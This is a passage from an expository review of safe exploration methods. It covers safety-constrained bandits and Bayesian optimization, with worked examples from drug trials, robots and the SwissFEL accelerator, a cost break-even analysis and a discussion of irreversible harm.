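Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, work out the minimum number of trials a safe search needs. They imagine a scientist comparing several drugs. Each unit of drug $i$ has an unknown benefit $\theta_i$ and an unknown side effect $\mu_i$, and every trial gives a noisy reading of both. The side effect must not exceed a limit $\gamma$, so the largest safe dose is $\gamma/\mu_i$ and the most benefit the drug can safely give is $\gamma\theta_i/\mu_i$. The scientist wants to find the drug, $i^*$, for which this benefit is highest.

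Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which drug $i$ falls short of $i^*$, and let $r_i = \theta_i/\mu_i$ be its benefit per unit of side effect. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the scientist accepts a probability $\delta$ of naming the wrong drug, the average number of trials $\tau$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \ge \frac{2}{3} \ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta} \; \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{1 + r_{i^*}^2 + r_i^2}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

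The 1 in the numerator is the usual term for telling two noisy benefits apart. The rest accounts for locating the safety limit, because the scientist can't tell how much good a drug can safely do without knowing how much of it a patient can take. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and a drug has a benefit of 5 at its largest safe dose. An error of 0.1 in the side effect at that dose shifts the estimated limit by about 10 per cent, and so shifts the estimated best safe benefit by about 0.5. An error of 0.1 in the benefit shifts the estimated best safe benefit by only 0.1.

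Wang and colleagues' tests include two drugs, again with $\gamma = 1$. Per unit, the first has a benefit of 1 and a side effect of 1, so its best safe benefit is 1. The second has a benefit of 0.9 and a side effect of 1.5 per unit, so its best safe benefit is 0.6. With $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 37 trials. It would be about 16 if the limit did not have to be located.

This bound reflects the restriction to safe doses but not the work of certifying them step by step, because it applies even to a scientist who may use every safe dose from the first day. In this linear model, one reading at ten times the largest safe dose would be as informative as 100 readings at that dose, because the signal would be ten times as strong and the noise would be the same.

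In theory, certification adds little to the number of trials needed. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that tries each drug at the largest dose it has certified, and drops a drug once its best possible benefit is below what another drug is certain to offer. The number of trials matches the lower bound, apart from constants, logarithms and terms that do not depend on how similar the drugs are. Those terms can be large, and one grows like $1/\gamma^8$, which is about 15,000 per drug for $\gamma = 0.3$. This is only an upper bound, so the algorithm may need far fewer trials, but the theory doesn't show that certification adds few trials when a study has room for only 50.

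SafeOpt also runs some trials that aren't needed for safety. In tests with 5, 10 and 20 options and linear responses, Wang and colleagues' algorithm identified the best option in far fewer trials than SafeOpt, and neither algorithm ran an unsafe trial. SafeOpt used some of its trials to find the largest safe value of options that were already clearly inferior.

In a second test, with curved dose responses, a related algorithm needed about half as many trials as SafeOpt. That comparison is less fair. If the benefit can jump just below the limit, trials at safe doses can never rule out a drug, so Wang and colleagues allow the side effect to exceed the limit by a small tolerance. The algorithm has to try a dose at or above the limit before it can discard a drug, so when they say that no method tried an unsafe dose, they must be counting doses within the tolerance as safe. The test was also easy,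 because the best drug produced about half of the maximum response at its largest safe dose and the others produced almost none.

The tolerance loosens the rule slightly, which makes it possible to answer a question that would otherwise be unanswerable. But halving the tolerance can quadruple one term in the bound on the number of trials.

### When every round counts

A company that earns money during the search cares about its total loss as well as the number of trials. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) separates out the part of this loss due to caution. The learner minimises an unknown linear loss $\mu \cdot x$ while keeping $\mu \cdot Bx \le c$ in every round, where $B$ and $c$ are known. It never measures the constraint directly, but it can estimate $\mu$ from the losses it observes.

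The seed is the region of decisions with $\lVert Bx \rVert \le c/S$, which are all certain to be safe if $\mu$ has length at most $S$. The algorithm first tries random decisions from this region to estimate $\mu$. Then, among the decisions it can certify as safe, it chooses the one that looks best under optimistic assumptions. Until it has certified the best safe decision $x^*$, it may have to choose a worse one, and Amani and colleagues call this extra loss the "regret of safety".

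How much regret caution adds depends on the safety gap $\Delta = c - \mu \cdot Bx^*$, the distance between the best safe decision and the limit. If the gap is known to be positive, the learner can calculate how many rounds of initial exploration are enough to certify $x^*$. Regret then grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, as it does without a safety constraint. If the gap is zero or unknown, the proven bound grows like $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that bound is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

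The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. Initial exploration for $T'$ rounds loses about $T'$. The certified region then still falls short of $x^*$ by about $1/\sqrt{T'}$, which adds a loss of about $T/\sqrt{T'}$ over the rest of the run. The two losses are equal when $T' = T^{2/3}$, so a run of a million rounds should start with about 10,000 rounds of exploration.

Even in the favourable case, exploration can take many rounds. The length of the exploration phase grows only logarithmically with $T$, but it also grows with $1/\Delta^2$ and as the seed region shrinks. Suppose there are ten parameters, decisions have a length of at most 1, the seed region has a radius of 0.1, the gap is 0.5, the confidence multiplier is 3 and $B$ is the identity matrix. The formula then gives more than 280,000 rounds of exploration.

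Khezeli and Bitar achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ from a single baseline decision. They assume that its reward is at least a known value $b_0$ and that the safety threshold $b$ is strictly lower. They don't need to know the safety gap because reward and safety are the same quantity in their problem, so the best decision, which earns at least $b_0$, lies at least $b_0 - b$ above the threshold. Their result therefore does not contradict the slower rate of Amani and colleagues, whose best decision may lie exactly at the safety limit.

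Khezeli and Bitar also compared their algorithm with one that protects only the running total of reward, like the conservative bandits described earlier. In 250 simulated runs with two parameters, their algorithm kept the expected reward above the threshold in every round, while the looser one let it fall below early on. The stricter algorithm lost more reward at first.

In their settings, the baseline earned 2.24 per round and the best decision earned 2.4. A first exploratory round, which mixed 22.4 per cent of a random decision into the baseline, earned about 2.05 on average. Each such round therefore lost about 0.19 relative to the baseline, while each later round at the best decision gained 0.16. Making up the loss from 100 exploratory rounds would take about 120 rounds at the best decision, so exploring this much is a good choice for a website that runs for years but a poor one for a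 trial that ends after 150 patients.

### Costs outside the search

Missing a better setting causes losses that continue after the search ends, like the 0.85 that the therapist lost in every round on the earlier dial. The total loss is the shortfall per round multiplied by the number of rounds the setting stays in use. For a machine that runs for ten years, this total can easily outweigh the cost of a few hundred trials.

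Preparing the seed also takes work that comparisons of algorithms usually leave out. Khezeli and Bitar set $b_0$ to the baseline's true reward, which a real clinic could only estimate from records. If single readings have a standard deviation of 1, as in their simulation, it takes about 540 readings at the baseline to get a 99 per cent lower bound 0.1 below the average. Using the worst-case reward described earlier requires no readings, but in their example it is −2.25 for a decision whose true reward is 2.24.

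The model also needs data. Sukhija and colleagues chose the settings for their robot arm using a simulator and controlled experiments, which are not counted in the 50 trials per run. This preparation takes little extra work for an operator who already has good records and a validated simulator, but for someone starting with an unfamiliar patient or a new machine, it may take more work than the search.

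### Computation

Ordinary SafeOpt checks every decision on a grid, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten values per parameter, there are 10,000 decisions for four parameters and ten billion for ten parameters. Finding the expanders is even slower if the program compares every certified decision with every uncertified one. If half the decisions are certified, there are 25 million pairs to compare for four parameters. For ten parameters, a computer that checked a billion pairs per second would need almost 800 years to choose one trial.

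Fiedler and colleagues say that the method becomes impractical above three dimensions.

In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) avoid the large grid by searching along one line at a time. Their algorithm, LineBO, draws a line through the best decision found so far, searches that line for a better one, and draws a new line through the result. Each line might have 100 points, regardless of the number of parameters. The direction can be random, change a single parameter, or follow an estimate of the steepest improvement. All lines share one Gaussian process, so trials on earlier lines inform the search on later ones. The safe version, SafeLineBO, runs SafeOpt on each line.

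In a ten-dimensional test without safety constraints, LineBO took about a tenth as long per step as standard Bayesian optimization. In theory, though, it can need many lines. With random directions, halving the bound on the distance from the global optimum takes about twice as many lines if the function varies in only three dimensions, and 32 times as many if it varies in eleven. Progress is much faster near a good local optimum.

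Kirschner and colleagues used the method on SwissFEL, an accelerator that produces X-ray pulses for experiments. Operators regularly retune it, which takes time researchers could use for measurements. The algorithm adjusted 5 to 40 parameters to increase the pulse energy. Each reading took 0.4 seconds, so an algorithm that needed minutes to choose the next setting would have been too slow to be useful.

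The researchers deliberately detuned the machine, then ran LineBO and Nelder–Mead, a standard search method for accelerators, twice each from the same starting point. LineBO improved the pulse energy faster and reached a higher final value. In a separate test, SafeLineBO kept the pulse energy above a required minimum. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, it had exceeded the previous expert setting.

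The safe version converged faster than the ordinary one in this test because the constraint kept it out of poor regions. Caution can therefore save trials when unsafe settings also perform badly. But the constraint protected the users' beam, not the accelerator. A limit on electron losses would have tested safety more seriously, but the loss monitors were unavailable for technical reasons. The tests show that the method is practical on a large machine, but two runs per method in the main comparison and one reported run with 40 parameters are too few to establish how often it fails.

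Searching along lines can also put good decisions out of reach. Suppose the safe region is shaped like a U, with the seed at the top of one arm and the best decision at the top of the other. A straight line between them crosses unsafe territory. Following the U may require moving through worse decisions, but LineBO always draws its next line through the best decision found so far. Kirschner and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt can solve such cases and LineBO cannot. They expect this to matter little in practice, especially when the best decision is far from the limit.

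LoS-GP-UCB, the variant of LoSBO that Fiedler and colleagues designed for more dimensions, searches the whole certified region without a grid. Under the Lipschitz certificate, each reading $y$ certifies a ball around the decision tried, with radius $(y - E - h)/L$. After 100 trials from a single seed, there are at most 101 balls. In each ball, the algorithm starts from a few points and moves uphill to look for the highest upper confidence bound. With ten starting points per ball, it runs about 1,000 short searches, which can run in parallel, instead of evaluating ten billion grid points.

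LoS-GP-UCB has no expanders, so in principle it can get stuck in the same way as Safe-UCB. On 100 one-dimensional functions, with 1,000 runs each, it performed only slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt with valid bounds. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on standard test functions with two, six and ten parameters, for 100 trials per run, but they compared it only with random search, so these tests don't show how it compares with LineBO.

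Neither method removes the need for trials. In ten dimensions, halving a ball's radius cuts its volume to about a thousandth, so a slightly worse reading or a slightly higher Lipschitz constant can greatly shrink the certified region. Fiedler and colleagues similarly say that modern software can handle the extra dimensions, but exploring them remains difficult.

### Rules that permit some failures

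Constrained optimization requires only the final answer to be safe, so the learner can try an unsafe option to find out how bad it is. Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, calculate how much this freedom helps. Their bound on the number of trials has a safety term, for finding out which options are safe, and an optimality term, for finding out which are worse than the best safe one. The learner can discard an option for either reason, so it only has to prove whichever is easier.

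Suppose one option performs 0.05 better than the best safe option but exceeds the safety limit by 1. The number of readings needed to detect a difference grows roughly with one over the square of that difference, so measuring the performance difference takes about 400 times as many readings as detecting the violation. If an option instead exceeds the limit by only 0.05 but performs worse by 1, showing that it performs worse takes far fewer readings than showing that it is unsafe.

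A strict learner can avoid both options without proving anything about them. It does worse than a constrained learner when an option is safe and good but too different from the seed to certify, because the constrained learner can try it anyway. The looser guarantee of Camilleri and colleagues also allows the final answer to exceed the limit by a small tolerance, so an engineer should set the learner's limit slightly below the real one.

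Some failures produce no measurement. If a jumping robot falls over, for example, there may be no valid jump height to record. Engineers often enter a fixed penalty instead, but its size is hard to choose. If the penalty is too mild, the algorithm may keep returning to settings that crash, and if it is too severe, good settings nearby look bad. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020) therefore uses a model that takes in the reward after a success but only the fact that the trial failed after a crash. A four-legged robot learned to jump with this method.

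Stenger and colleagues reasonably treat such crash constraints as a separate kind of problem. A safety certificate requires a measurement of how far a trial was from the limit. A crash-aware method works without that measurement, but it finds the dangerous region by crashing there, so it suits a robot that can fall over and get up again.

A failure budget fixes in advance how many failures are permitted. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (2020) points out that earlier constrained methods ignored how many failures were left, while SafeOpt works with a budget of zero. The remaining budget affects which trials are sensible. With 50 trials and ten permitted failures left, an engineer could accept an average failure risk of 20 per cent per trial, but that falls to 2 per cent if only one failure is left. A budget suits a laboratory that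 has, say, five spare propellers and won't need them after the experiment.

Long-term constraints limit the total constraint value over the whole run. According to Sridharan and Yoo, an algorithm from 2012 kept regret to about $\sqrt{T}$ and total violation to about $T^{3/4}$, and a later one reduced total violation to a constant. Those results assume that the learner knows the constraints, so they don't measure the regret or violation incurred in discovering one. For unknown linear constraints, Sridharan and Yoo's own method keeps both totals to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, even when it starts from the seed where a strict learner stays stuck forever. A stuck learner that loses 0.1 per round loses 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, while $\sqrt{T}$ is 100.

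This rule suits quantities that really do add up and cancel out, such as a monthly energy allowance, but not pain.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose an engineer has to tune a walking robot and can choose between two methods that find equally good controllers. The numbers are invented.

| | Permissive method | Strict method |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 100 |
| Expected failures | 6 | 0.5 |
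| Cost of the trials, at €20 each | €800 | €2,000 |

Strict caution pays when

$$\text{failures avoided} \times \text{cost of one failure} > \text{cost of the extra trials}.$$

The strict method avoids 5.5 failures and costs €1,200 more in trials, so it saves money if a failure costs more than about €218. If someone only has to pick up the robot and check it, which costs €50, the permissive method is cheaper. If a fall usually breaks a €2,000 gearbox, the strict method saves €9,800.

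The other costs also belong on the right-hand side. Suppose preparing the seed and the model costs €1,000, and the permissive method finds a controller worth €3,000 more over the robot's lifetime. Caution then costs €5,200 in total, and the break-even point rises to about €945 per failure.

We can apply the same calculation to the few experiments described earlier that counted both trials and failures. On the Furuta pendulum, GoSafe took over 120 trials without a failure, while a constrained method averaged 23 trials and 8.5 failures. Caution was worthwhile there only if one failure was as bad as about 11 extra trials, and setting a pendulum upright is surely less trouble than that. Caution had almost no drawback on the simulated robot arm's path-following task, where the strict and constrained methods ran the same number of trials and performed about equally well, but the constrained one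 had over 15 unsafe trials per run.

In Fiedler and colleagues' synthetic tests, replacing the fixed multiplier of 2 with valid bounds reduced unsafe runs from 3.95 per cent to zero, but lowered final performance by 6.3 percentage points. On average, the valid bounds were better only if the damage from an unsafe run exceeded about 1.6 times the best decision's entire margin above the threshold. LoSBO avoids this trade-off if its Lipschitz constant and noise limit are correct.

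### Why the calculation fails for irreversible harm

The calculation assumes that the engineer can repair the robot after each failure and continue. If the first fall destroys the only robot, the run ends without a finished controller. Assuming independent trials, the permissive method has a 99.8 per cent chance of at least one fall in 40 trials. Even the strict method, which averages half a failure, has a 39 per cent chance in 100 trials. An average number of failures that is acceptable for a repairable robot is unacceptable if the robot can't be replaced, so the engineer should then look at the probability of any failure during the whole run.

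Even with a very high price on the harm, the decision would depend on an arbitrary price and a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose someone values a permanent injury at €10 million. The €1,200 for extra trials is then worth paying if it prevents more than 1.2 injuries per 10,000 courses of treatment. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the permissive method injures fewer patients than that, researchers would need about 25,000 courses without an injury.

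The choice of safety rule also depends on who bears the harm. An engineer who breaks a gearbox to save on trials bears the loss and gets the benefit, but when a clinic saves time by accepting a few more injuries, the injured patients bear the harm and the benefit goes mostly to others. When harm falls on others in this way, it is more sensible to limit the risk of the whole course first, then find the most efficient method within that limit.

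That limit cannot always be as low as possible, because a slow search can also do permanent harm. If a patient's muscles are wasting away, a method that needs 400 careful sessions may leave less function to restore than one that needs 50. The therapist then has to weigh the risk from stimulation against the risk from delay, and should discuss both with the patient before the first trial.
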